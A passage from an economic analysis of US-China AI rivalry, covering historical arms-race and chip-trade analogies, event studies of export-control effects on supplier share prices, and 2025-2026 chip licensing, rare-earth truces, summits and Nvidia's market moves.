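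For investors, coordination can affect who profits as well as how intensely countries compete. The 1980s chip agreement between the United States and Japan worked somewhat like a cartel, raising suppliers' profits in both countries at their customers' expense. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI computing capacity, owners of existing data centres might gain in the same way, while businesses that rent computing power would pay more.

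### How far these cases apply to AI

| | Warships | Missile defence | Moon programme | Memory chips | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments | Governments | Governments | Companies | Mostly private investors and companies |
| Civilian buyers | None for armour and heavy guns | None | Few | Many | Many |
| Copying | Slow, needs large works | Slow | Slow | Possible for rich firms | Easy for released models, hard for advanced chips |
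| Checking limits | Ships are easy to see | Satellites can see the sites | No limits agreed | Sellers can hide prices | Data centres are visible, their work is not |
| End point | None | None | First landing | None | Disputed |

A government that is the only customer can end an industry's orders overnight, as happened to the workers in Montana. No government has that power over AI, because private investors now pay for most of the construction. An agreement would cut orders only if it limited how much computing power companies could buy or use. But private investors can withdraw for reasons unrelated to China, and AI suppliers cannot count on the kind of help the Admiralty gave its armour makers.

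AI looks more like the chip industry than the warship yards because it has many civilian buyers. Irwin notes that the military bought about half of American chip output in the early 1960s but only 10 per cent by 1981. By the time of the dispute with Japan, chip makers depended on the computer business far more than on the Pentagon. Civilian customers can also resist a policy that raises their costs, though IBM and its allies needed several years to do so.

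AI is easier to copy than a battleship, so a lead in it may bring a smaller or shorter-lived reward. Easy copying also makes an agreement between two countries less secure. Samsung benefited from limits that bound only Japanese companies, and AI developers in other countries could likewise benefit from limits that bound only American and Chinese ones.

The 1922 and 1972 treaties limited large objects that took years to build, so each side could see whether the other was complying. The chip agreement set minimum prices, and companies evaded them within months. A limit on the number or size of AI data centres would resemble the treaties, but restricting what developers may train inside them would be closer to setting minimum prices, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

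The Moon race had a finish line that both sides could recognise, and American spending fell soon after the United States crossed it. Governments may never agree that one of them has won an AI race, since companies can keep improving their systems and rivals can keep catching up. AI suppliers might therefore receive orders for longer than NASA's contractors did, but investors would not know when to expect spending to fall.

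None of these cases includes the main hazard in the formal models, a product that escapes its makers' control and harms both sides. A failed rocket hurt its owners and perhaps its crew, and unsold memory chips hurt their owners. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed both countries, but mainly if someone chose to use them or mistook a false alarm for an attack. Investors therefore can't use the returns of warship builders, weapons makers and chip companies to estimate how much to allow for a disaster caused by AI itself.

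## Statistical studies of export controls and geopolitical tension

The valuation example assumed that a hard race would cost an American chip exporter a fifth of its profit. The American government has added hundreds of Chinese companies to its Entity List and similar registers, most of them since 2014 and on many different dates. Researchers can therefore measure the losses of real suppliers by comparing American companies that sold to the listed companies with similar ones that did not.

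### How an event study works

Much of this research uses event studies, which measure how share prices move around an announcement. A researcher first takes a period well before the announcement and estimates how closely each share follows the market. Then, for each day around the announcement,

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market.

Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1 per cent on the day the government lists one of the company's customers, the share should fall 1.2 per cent. If it falls 3.7 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors may react slowly, then averages the totals across companies. More elaborate versions also adjust for how shares in small, cheap or profitable companies are performing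 at the time.

The method measures only the effect of news that investors did not expect. If they already saw a 60 per cent chance of a listing that would cut a company's value by 5 per cent, the announcement would lower its price by only about 2 per cent. The researcher also subtracts market movements, so the result omits any harm the policy does to shares in general. Prices alone can't show whether investors expect lower profits or have started to demand a higher return, and investors' expectations may turn out to be wrong.

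One listing can affect dozens of suppliers on the same day. If other news also moves their shares together, they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. Among 156 companies, an average correlation of 0.02 between abnormal returns would roughly double the margin of error.

### What American suppliers lose

The most detailed estimates come from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper that Crosignani, Han and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in February 2025. They collected the names of Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related lists, one for military users and one for buyers that American officials could not check. They then used a supply-chain database to identify these organisations' American suppliers. The share-price sample has 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. There are more events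 than suppliers because a supplier can have several listed customers and the government sometimes lists a customer's subsidiaries later.

Crosignani and colleagues measured abnormal returns from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after it. Suppliers' shares fell an average of 2.5 per cent relative to predicted returns. Most of the decline came within a few days, and it lasted through the end of the window. They estimated the average loss at $857 million per supplier and the total at $130 billion.

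Both figures appear in the first version of the paper *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) and in the revision. The first version also reported that non-American competitors selling to the listed Chinese customers gained revenue and profit, but in the revision only the revenue gain is statistically significant.

The $130 billion total is less certain than the average percentage fall. It is the average loss multiplied by 156, not a sum of each company's loss. A loss of $857 million from a 2.5 per cent fall implies the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so very large companies dominate the total. If their shares fell by a smaller percentage than those of small suppliers, the total is too high. For a window ending two days after the announcement, the average fall was 2.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.8 per cent. Applying that range to the same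 companies would give a total between about $80 billion and $200 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues also examined company accounts from three years before a listing to three years after it. They compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
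| Operating profit | Lower by 25% of its average level |
| Cash flow | Lower by 20% of its average level |
| Number of employees | 6.6% lower |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships with Chinese customers ended | 50–75% more |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |

Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list. They may have worried that these customers would be listed next, or would resell restricted goods to a listed company and expose the supplier to penalties. The suppliers did not gain enough new customers in the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia to replace those they lost. Banks reduced their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and lent to them for shorter periods, but left credit lines unchanged.

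The way the main tests selected suppliers may overstate the effects on company accounts. When the government listed a Chinese customer more than once, these tests kept the supplier only if the first listing also caused its largest share-price fall. This rule removed 17 of 156 cases and favoured suppliers that investors expected to suffer. Crosignani and colleagues report that including every case gives similar but noisier results.

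A 2.5 per cent fall in share prices is consistent with the loss of a quarter of operating profit if investors expected the loss to be temporary. For a company worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a quarter of that profit for two years would reduce its value by about 2.5 per cent. Steady capital spending also suggests that companies did not think their long-term prospects had changed much. The exporter in the earlier example lost a fifth of its profit permanently, so its value fell much further.

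Other event studies give similar results. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen, 2021) examined Entity List additions in 2016 and 2019 and found that suppliers' risk-adjusted returns fell by 2.2 percentage points. Suppliers with closer ties to the listed companies lost more, which makes it less likely that unrelated news caused the fall. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft, estimated a fall of 2.7 per cent over the eleven days around the first news report of a listing.

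These three estimates aren't independent tests, because all of them include the May 2019 listing of the telecommunications company Huawei, which affected more American suppliers than any other event in Liu and colleagues' data. They do show that the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of dates or statistical model.

### Did suppliers' profits really fall?

Bai and Li (2026), in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, looked only at Huawei and reached a different conclusion about profits. They compared 39 of its American suppliers with 506 companies that competed in the same product markets but never sold to Huawei. They found no significant overall effect on return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of total assets) from 2015 to 2023.

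The average combines companies that responded in different ways. Fourteen stopped supplying Huawei for at least part of the period after 2020, 15 continued throughout, and ten sold to it for the first time. Neither the companies that stopped nor those that continued did worse than their competitors by a statistically significant margin. The ten new suppliers had a return on assets 4 to 5 percentage points higher than comparable companies.

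Bai and Li explain this with real options theory, which also describes when a company should delay building a factory. The rules required licences but did not ban all sales, and regulators could later loosen or tighten them, so a supplier that left Huawei gave up the chance of better conditions later. Suppliers with many other customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave, because they could sell their output elsewhere. Among companies that had not sold to Huawei before, those with little debt were more likely to start. The companies that started were presumably those that expected to gain from it, so their profits don't show what a typical company would have gained.

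Several differences could explain why Bai and Li find no overall loss when Crosignani and colleagues find a large one. Some other listed customers may have been harder to keep than Huawei, which continued to buy from American companies under temporary general licences for more than a year after its listing. Because of those licences, Bai and Li date the start of the restrictions to 2020, so any losses in 2019 would fall in the "before" period and make the later decline look smaller. With only 14 companies leaving and 15 staying, the tests could also miss a moderate loss.

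Evidence from other countries and controls is mixed too. A VoxEU column reports that Huawei's Japanese suppliers exported less in 2020, especially to unaffiliated companies in China, but moved sales to less risky destinations and suffered little overall. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, studied American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014 and found that affected companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. It also found that the share of American exports under some form of control doubled between 2010 and 2024.

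Investors can therefore expect a surprise listing to lower a supplier's share price by 2 or 3 per cent on average. How much profit the supplier eventually loses depends on whether the government grants licences and whether other customers want the same product.

### Who replaces the American suppliers?

Crosignani and colleagues report that listed Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones, while the companies' total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Some also bought more from companies outside the United States. For example, Chinese chip makers kept buying lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, from the Dutch company ASML for years before the Netherlands also restricted those sales.

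Investors appear to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu and colleagues found that the shares of listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48 per cent more than expected around the announcements. Their later conference poster repeats that figure and reports a loss of 2.93 per cent for the American suppliers, although it describes a longer window of 21 days. The percentages don't show whether Chinese investors gained as much money as American investors lost, because the companies differ in size.

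Liu and colleagues estimate that Chinese suppliers' return on assets rose modestly, by about 0.4 percentage points, a marginal result. They identified 126 publicly listed suppliers but could confirm only 74 as suppliers to the sanctioned company before the sanctions. The others may have become suppliers because their products were improving, which would exaggerate the estimated benefit of the controls.

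It is also unclear how much the controls encouraged Chinese innovation. In the January 2025 draft, the listed companies and their industry peers spent more on research and filed more patents. The listed companies' direct suppliers increased their share of research staff but did not clearly spend more on research, and the draft describes a fall in their patenting. The later poster reports more innovation among suppliers, mostly at state-owned companies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones and found that listing did not increase research spending.

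Chinese companies listed under U.S. export controls seem to shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing reduces revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. They find no significant change in the solvency ratio, a sign of whether a company can meet its debts, so most listed companies probably survive. Their data include private companies but don't reliably capture business moved to new affiliates, so the true decline may be smaller. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government.

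The harm can also spread through ownership. *Financial Sanction Spillovers and Firm Interdependence* (Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman, 2025) studies American action against Tencent, a Chinese technology group that holds stakes in many other businesses, and finds losses at Tencent and other Chinese companies. According to Bai and Li's summary, American and foreign companies in which Tencent owned a significant stake suffered average abnormal losses of $1.5 billion. An American company can therefore be exposed to a hard race through its shareholders even if it sells nothing to China.

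### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

Listings affect particular customers, so their effects can't show what would happen if American chip makers lost all their sales to China. *Decoupling Risks*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates that they would lose about $77 billion in revenue in the first year. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, and it recommends keeping chip export controls "to a minimum".

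ITIF reaches the $77 billion figure by assuming that American companies lose all their chip sales to China. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of them. ITIF also calculates milder cases.

| Assumed loss of American chip sales to China | Lost yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| All | $76.7 billion |
| Half | $38.4 billion |
| A quarter | $19.2 billion |
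| A tenth, representing Entity List controls | $7.7 billion |

ITIF then assumes that research spending stays at 17.7 per cent of revenue, so losing all sales to China would cut that spending by nearly $14 billion. Companies elsewhere would take over the lost sales in proportion to their current market shares. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion, because Chinese companies still have small shares of the market for most types of chip.

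The model estimates how much revenue is at stake, but it doesn't predict what would happen. It assumes American companies find no new buyers for the chips they can't sell in China. That may be realistic for a standard chip in a slump, but not for an AI chip that other customers are waiting to buy. ITIF also leaves out any American attempt to stop foreign companies from taking over the lost sales. Its $77 billion is one year of revenue, so it can't be added to the $130 billion fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations of many years of profit.

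So far, the evidence on research spending is less alarming than the model. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research budgets, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Liu and colleagues, however, found that affected American suppliers' patents became less valuable and received fewer citations. Most of the period CSIS studied came before anything close to full decoupling, and its sample includes foreign companies that may have gained from the controls.

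### Do these losses mean the controls have failed?

In the published debate *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Macchiavelli, who wrote the New York Fed paper with three others, argues that controls reduce American influence over China and encourage Chinese independence. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that he gives too little weight to national security. They accept that controls cost American companies sales, but think the more important question is whether China would have advanced faster without the controls.

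Researchers can't answer that question from the share-price studies alone. A control that prevents a valuable sale will usually cost the supplier money, whether the policy works as intended or China buys an equally good product elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the Chinese buyer could do afterwards.

Girishankar and Borman cite reports that Chinese AI developers pay twice the market price for smuggled advanced chips. If those reports are right, the controls raise costs without cutting off supply. The decline that Albertson and colleagues measured at listed companies also suggests that replacements were imperfect. But China was trying to become self-sufficient before the recent controls, and nobody can observe how quickly it would have progressed without them.

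An export control can succeed as security policy and still lose investors money. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a dominant country gains from such restrictions even though they destroy some value at its own companies. A large loss also doesn't mean the government will reverse the policy. Girishankar and Borman criticise the Trump administration for loosening chip restrictions in trade talks, and their own approach would make controls harder to bargain away.

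### Do investors demand more when war seems likelier?

Export controls affect companies with particular customers, but the risk of war could change the return that investors demand on almost every share. The widely used Geopolitical Risk Index, which Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), tracks the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism, military threats and similar dangers. It rose sharply around both world wars, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

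Caldara and Iacoviello found that higher readings of their geopolitical risk index tend to precede lower investment and employment in the United States. Both threats and actual conflicts contribute. Investment falls more in industries more exposed to geopolitical risk, and companies that face more of it invest less. This fits models in which uncertainty makes waiting more valuable.

The index can rise after a terrorist attack and may barely respond to a new licence rule for AI chips, so it doesn't measure the intensity of the race between the United States and China. Research on tension between the two countries is more relevant. Liu and colleagues cite work by Rogers and colleagues, who found that this tension reduces investment by American companies. Liu and colleagues also cite an estimate that American and Chinese tariff announcements reduced the value of companies listed on American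 stock exchanges by $1.7 trillion, far more than the New York Fed's figure for suppliers with customers on export-control lists. Tariffs affect many more businesses than export controls do, and an event study of selected suppliers would miss most of a market-wide fall.

In *War Discourse and Disaster Premium* (2023), Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong tested whether fear of war raises the return investors demand. They used a computer model to measure how much attention the *New York Times* gave to war and other topics in seven million articles over 160 years. When the newspaper discussed war more, American shares tended to earn higher returns afterwards, as one would expect if fear of war raises the return investors demand.

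The relationship is weak, however. Discussion of war explained only a little over 1 per cent of the variation in later returns in periods not used to fit the model. Investors may also have overreacted to the danger, in which case the later gains came from prices correcting rather than from compensation for risk. American data have the survivor problem described earlier, since they leave out markets like Russia's, where shareholders lost everything after 1917.

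This evidence supports assuming a higher required return in a hard race, as the valuation example does, but it can't show whether the increase should be one percentage point or five. It also covers the whole market rather than particular industries.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

The export-control studies are most informative about companies that make chips and chipmaking machines. Semiconductor companies account for 50 of the 156 American suppliers in Liu and colleagues' industry count, or 32 per cent. Others sell software, aircraft parts and communications equipment. In the New York Fed data, Chinese businesses made up an average of 9.4 per cent of affected suppliers' customers, with each customer counted equally regardless of how much it spent. A chip maker that earned a fifth of its revenue in China could lose much more than the average supplier.

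The share-price sample ends in 2022, just as the United States moved from listing individual buyers to restricting advanced AI chips for China as a whole. A supplier can sometimes replace a listed customer with another Chinese company, but not when the rule covers the entire country. Demand for AI chips has also grown a lot since then, so Nvidia, whose access to China has depended on changing licence rules, might be able to sell the chips it can't sell there to buyers in other countries.

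None of these studies measures the effect on companies that develop AI models or own data centres. These companies mostly buy chips, so a ban on sales to China might help the American ones by leaving more chips for them. It could hurt them if China retaliated by restricting minerals or other supplies. Entity List announcements are also not comparable to a war over Taiwan, which could interrupt supplies to all these companies at once because the world's most advanced chip factories are concentrated there.

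## US-China events of 2025 and 2026 and the market's response

The New York Fed's share-price data end well before 2025. In 2025 and 2026, the American and Chinese governments restricted whole classes of chips and minerals, then suspended or loosened several of those restrictions within months. They also held three summits in 2026, and many of the results were promises to act later.

| Date | Event | Rivalry | What took effect | What remained open |
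|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | American licence rule for Nvidia's H20 chip | Harder | Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China | Whether any licence would follow |
| July–August 2025 | American offer to license the H20 | Easier | Some licences | Chinese orders |
| 9 October 2025 | China's new rare-earth controls | Harder | Only part of the package | The widest rules, due in December |
| 30 October 2025 | Trade truce | Easier | Both sides suspended recent controls | A lasting settlement |
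| 15 January 2026 | American rule on the H200 chip | Easier | Case-by-case review of licences | Chinese orders |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing summit | Easier | Two boards for trade and investment | Relief from rare-earth shortages |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit | Easier | Extension of the truce | AI incident channel, tariff cuts |
| 16 November 2026 | American rule on chips in foreign data centres | Harder | New checks and licences, at once | Licences for pending sales |
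| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Easier | No change to chip or mineral rules | "Minimum guardrails", an action plan |

### Nvidia's licences for China

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could sell to China under earlier American limits. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for those sales too. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use, and recorded $4.5 billion in the quarter to April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

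The government reversed itself in July and promised licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. But Chinese regulators questioned whether the chip was secure and discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter to October Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, and its chief financial officer told investors that large orders had never come.

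Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences with a review of each application, but it did not approve any sale. The exporter must show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users.

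The rule also caps total shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. That cap will stop rising as American customers move to newer chips. Investors therefore could not treat the rule as a return to open trade, even if China had wanted as many H200s as it could get.

By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 chip and saying that China was trying to develop its own chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind.

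Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's products. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, cites a Reuters report that they had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. That is less than $12,000 a card, well below the usual price of an H200, so much of the interest was probably in cheaper products. Castellano notes that this interest did not represent orders or revenue.

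The two licensing decisions suggest that easing an export control may not restore the sales lost to it. Even if the United States allows Nvidia to sell, China can stop its companies from buying, and each new US restriction gives China another reason to prefer domestic suppliers. An investor who values a return to coordinated competition as if it would restore all the lost Chinese sales would probably be too optimistic.

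### The rare-earth controls and the truce

China's strongest response concerned rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chip-making machines and many other products. On 29 September 2025 the American government extended its export controls to affiliates of companies already on certain lists (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also planned to review supplies for making advanced chips case by case. The next day Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese goods.

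Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October, before China's widest rules were due to start. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. China would also end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would suspend its rule on affiliates for one year and cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points.

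The White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. That description was stronger than the terms, because a government can quickly reverse a suspension or a licence. In May 2026 the two governments were still discussing shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Each side had shown that it could damage the other's industries, and each held back partly because the other could retaliate. This resembles the repeated games in which the threat of renewed racing sustains restraint, but the truce covered trade and placed no limit on AI development.

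### Three summits and another chip rule

The May summit in Beijing produced more for farmers and aircraft makers than for AI companies. China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two governments set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet doesn't mention AI or chips, but CNAS reports that the leaders asked for a channel for AI talks. China agreed only to "address U.S. concerns" about rare earths. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit brought few major new deals.

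The September summit in Washington went further on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

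The United States and China announced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country, but they had not completed it when their leaders met again in November.

Three days before that meeting, the American government closed a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the most advanced American chips, which they could not buy. Tang (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, that the new rule requires foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Chip exporters also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that someone will divert the chips.

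The Commerce Department issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which let it skip much of the usual consultation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the new licences. The rule affects businesses well outside China. A data centre owner in Malaysia with Chinese tenants may lose customers, and an American cloud company may get some of the chips the Malaysian owner would have bought.

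Relations between Presidents Trump and Xi were improving while their governments' rules on AI technology were becoming stricter, and the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not reverse the tightening. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

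### How Nvidia's shares responded

Nvidia is the obvious company to watch because the American rules name its products and China accounted for $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its revenue in the year to January 2025. The table compares the change in its closing share price with that of the S&P 500 on the most important trading days. The fifth column subtracts the index's move from Nvidia's. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so the last column assumes that without the news they would have moved twice as much as the index. All figures are percentages.

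| Trading day | Main news | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Simple difference | Difference if Nvidia moves twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | H20 licence rule | −6.9 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −2.4 |
| 15 July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | +4.0 | −0.4 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| 10 October 2025 | Tariff threat after rare-earth controls | −4.9 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| 30 October 2025 | Truce | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
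| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales to be allowed | +1.7 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +2.4 |

Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion before the H20 news, so a market-adjusted fall of 2.4 to 4.6 per cent removed roughly $65 billion to $125 billion, or 12 to 23 times the largest charge the company had warned of. If half of its Chinese revenue was profit, the fall equalled about 8 to 15 years of profit from China. Investors seem to have expected a long loss of the Chinese market or further controls, not just a write-off of unsold chips.

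Other news affected chip shares that day. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, reported disappointing orders, and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned about the economic effects of tariffs. Subtracting the index's move removes most of the effect of the tariff warning but little of the effect of ASML's report.

The July promise brought a gain about as large as the April loss, but the sales in China that investors expected did not follow.

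Share prices fell sharply on 10 October after Trump threatened the tariff, a fall that is easily misattributed to the controls China had published the day before. On 9 October, the S&P 500 slipped by only 0.3 per cent and Nvidia's shares rose. The controls still mattered because they prompted the tariff threat, but investors may have cared less about the minerals themselves than about a wider trade war. Nvidia's fall was no larger than the market's decline would predict, if its shares normally move twice as much as the market.

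Shares did not rise on 30 October, when the leaders agreed the truce, because negotiators had announced its outline the previous weekend and shares had already risen on the Monday. Large technology companies were also reporting results that week, and Meta's shares fell by 11 per cent on 30 October. The market effect of the 2026 summits is even harder to measure. The leaders set the dates months in advance, and officials said before the Shenzhen trip that it would produce no Board of Trade agreements, so share prices could already have reflected a modest result by the time the leaders met.

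Chinese chip makers can gain from restrictions on Nvidia. On 22 August 2025 shares in Cambricon, an AI chip designer listed in Shanghai, rose by their daily limit of 20 per cent, while the Shanghai Composite index gained about 1.5 per cent. Reports had just appeared that Nvidia was asking suppliers to halt work on the H20, and DeepSeek had said that its newest model suited a coming generation of Chinese chips. Cambricon was also about to report first-half revenue of 2.9 billion yuan, more than forty times the figure a year earlier, so the rise can't be attributed to policy or earnings alone.

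Castellano puts the fall in Nvidia's shipments to China at 44 per cent. He expects the controls to give Cambricon, Huawei and other Chinese companies a protected home market, but acknowledges that limited manufacturing capacity and the cost of leaving CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could slow them down. The Chinese chip maker in the earlier valuation example faced a similar limit.

### The crisis over Nvidia's chief executive

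Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive makes it harder to isolate the market's response to the rule of 16 November 2026. The rule would otherwise be a natural event to study, since it took effect at once and directly concerned Nvidia's customers. Huang had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

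On 12 November Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14 per cent in early trading and closed 4.34 per cent lower, while the S&P 500 lost 0.35 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Relative to the market, Nvidia fell about 4 per cent. Shares in two other American chip companies, AMD and Broadcom, rose by more than 5 per cent. Tighter export rules would normally threaten AMD's sales to China too, so investors seem to have treated the news mainly as a problem for Nvidia and an opportunity for its competitors.

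AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put Nvidia's loss in market value for the week at about $800 billion. AFP published that figure less than half an hour after trading opened, when the shares were near their low for the day, so it overstates the loss at the close. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reports that the shares fell by 12.75 per cent over the five trading days to 13 November, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose.

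Nvidia was due to publish quarterly results on 17 November, the day after the new rule, and the Shenzhen summit followed two days later. A window around 16 November as long as the one Crosignani and colleagues used would include the resignation, the rule, the results, the summit and probably Huang's return. Hu and Liu (2026) report his return in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Adjusting for the general market cannot separate the effects of these events.

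The crisis did have some connection to the rivalry, though. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Hu and Liu report that Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration, and that members of both parties want to write stricter controls into law. The administration loosened the H200 rule on its own and suspended the rule on affiliates as part of the truce with China. It could not set aside a law so easily, so new legislation would make the loss of Chinese sales more lasting.

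### DeepSeek and a rival's success

The largest fall in Nvidia's shares during these two years came without any change in policy. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that developers could download free of charge and that performed close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent that day, so Nvidia's market-adjusted loss was 14 to 15.5 per cent, at least three times its loss on the H20 news.

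Investors feared that developers might need far fewer expensive chips than Nvidia's share price implied. Some probably also concluded that they had overestimated American companies' lead. These worries differ because a chip maker can survive a loss of American leadership if both countries keep buying chips, but not a collapse in the number of chips each developer needs. We can't tell from the share price how much each worry contributed to the fall. The fall came a week after the release, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of American download charts, so a study of the release date would miss most of it.

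Nvidia's shares regained 8.9 per cent the next day. The $5.6 million left out earlier research and the cost of the chips. Cheaper models could also attract more users and so increase total demand for computing.

New AI models don't usually hurt the share prices of companies tied to the technology. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely companies' share prices moved with the use of AI models. In the five days around releases by the leading developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. The response to other developers' releases was weaker. DeepSeek's effect was unusual because its success raised doubts about how much its competitors' suppliers would earn.

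Even under coordinated competition with stable trade rules, a rival can reduce a company's value by making a better or cheaper product. Those rules might even help the rival by giving it access to better chips. But a rival's success can also lead governments to race harder. Hu and Liu report that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own systems on the models' answers. In October the Department of Homeland Security told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

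### What the two governments want

Bessent says the United States doesn't want to separate its economy from China's and needs only to "de-risk". He also argues that American AI laboratories must keep their lead because this is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that he opposed and would not allow strong regulation of AI, which his administration calls "SI", for super intelligence.

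Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026). China also objects to the chip controls. Its Commerce Ministry warned that the bills before Congress would disrupt the global semiconductor industry. Its Foreign Ministry attributes China's technical progress to independent innovation and open cooperation.

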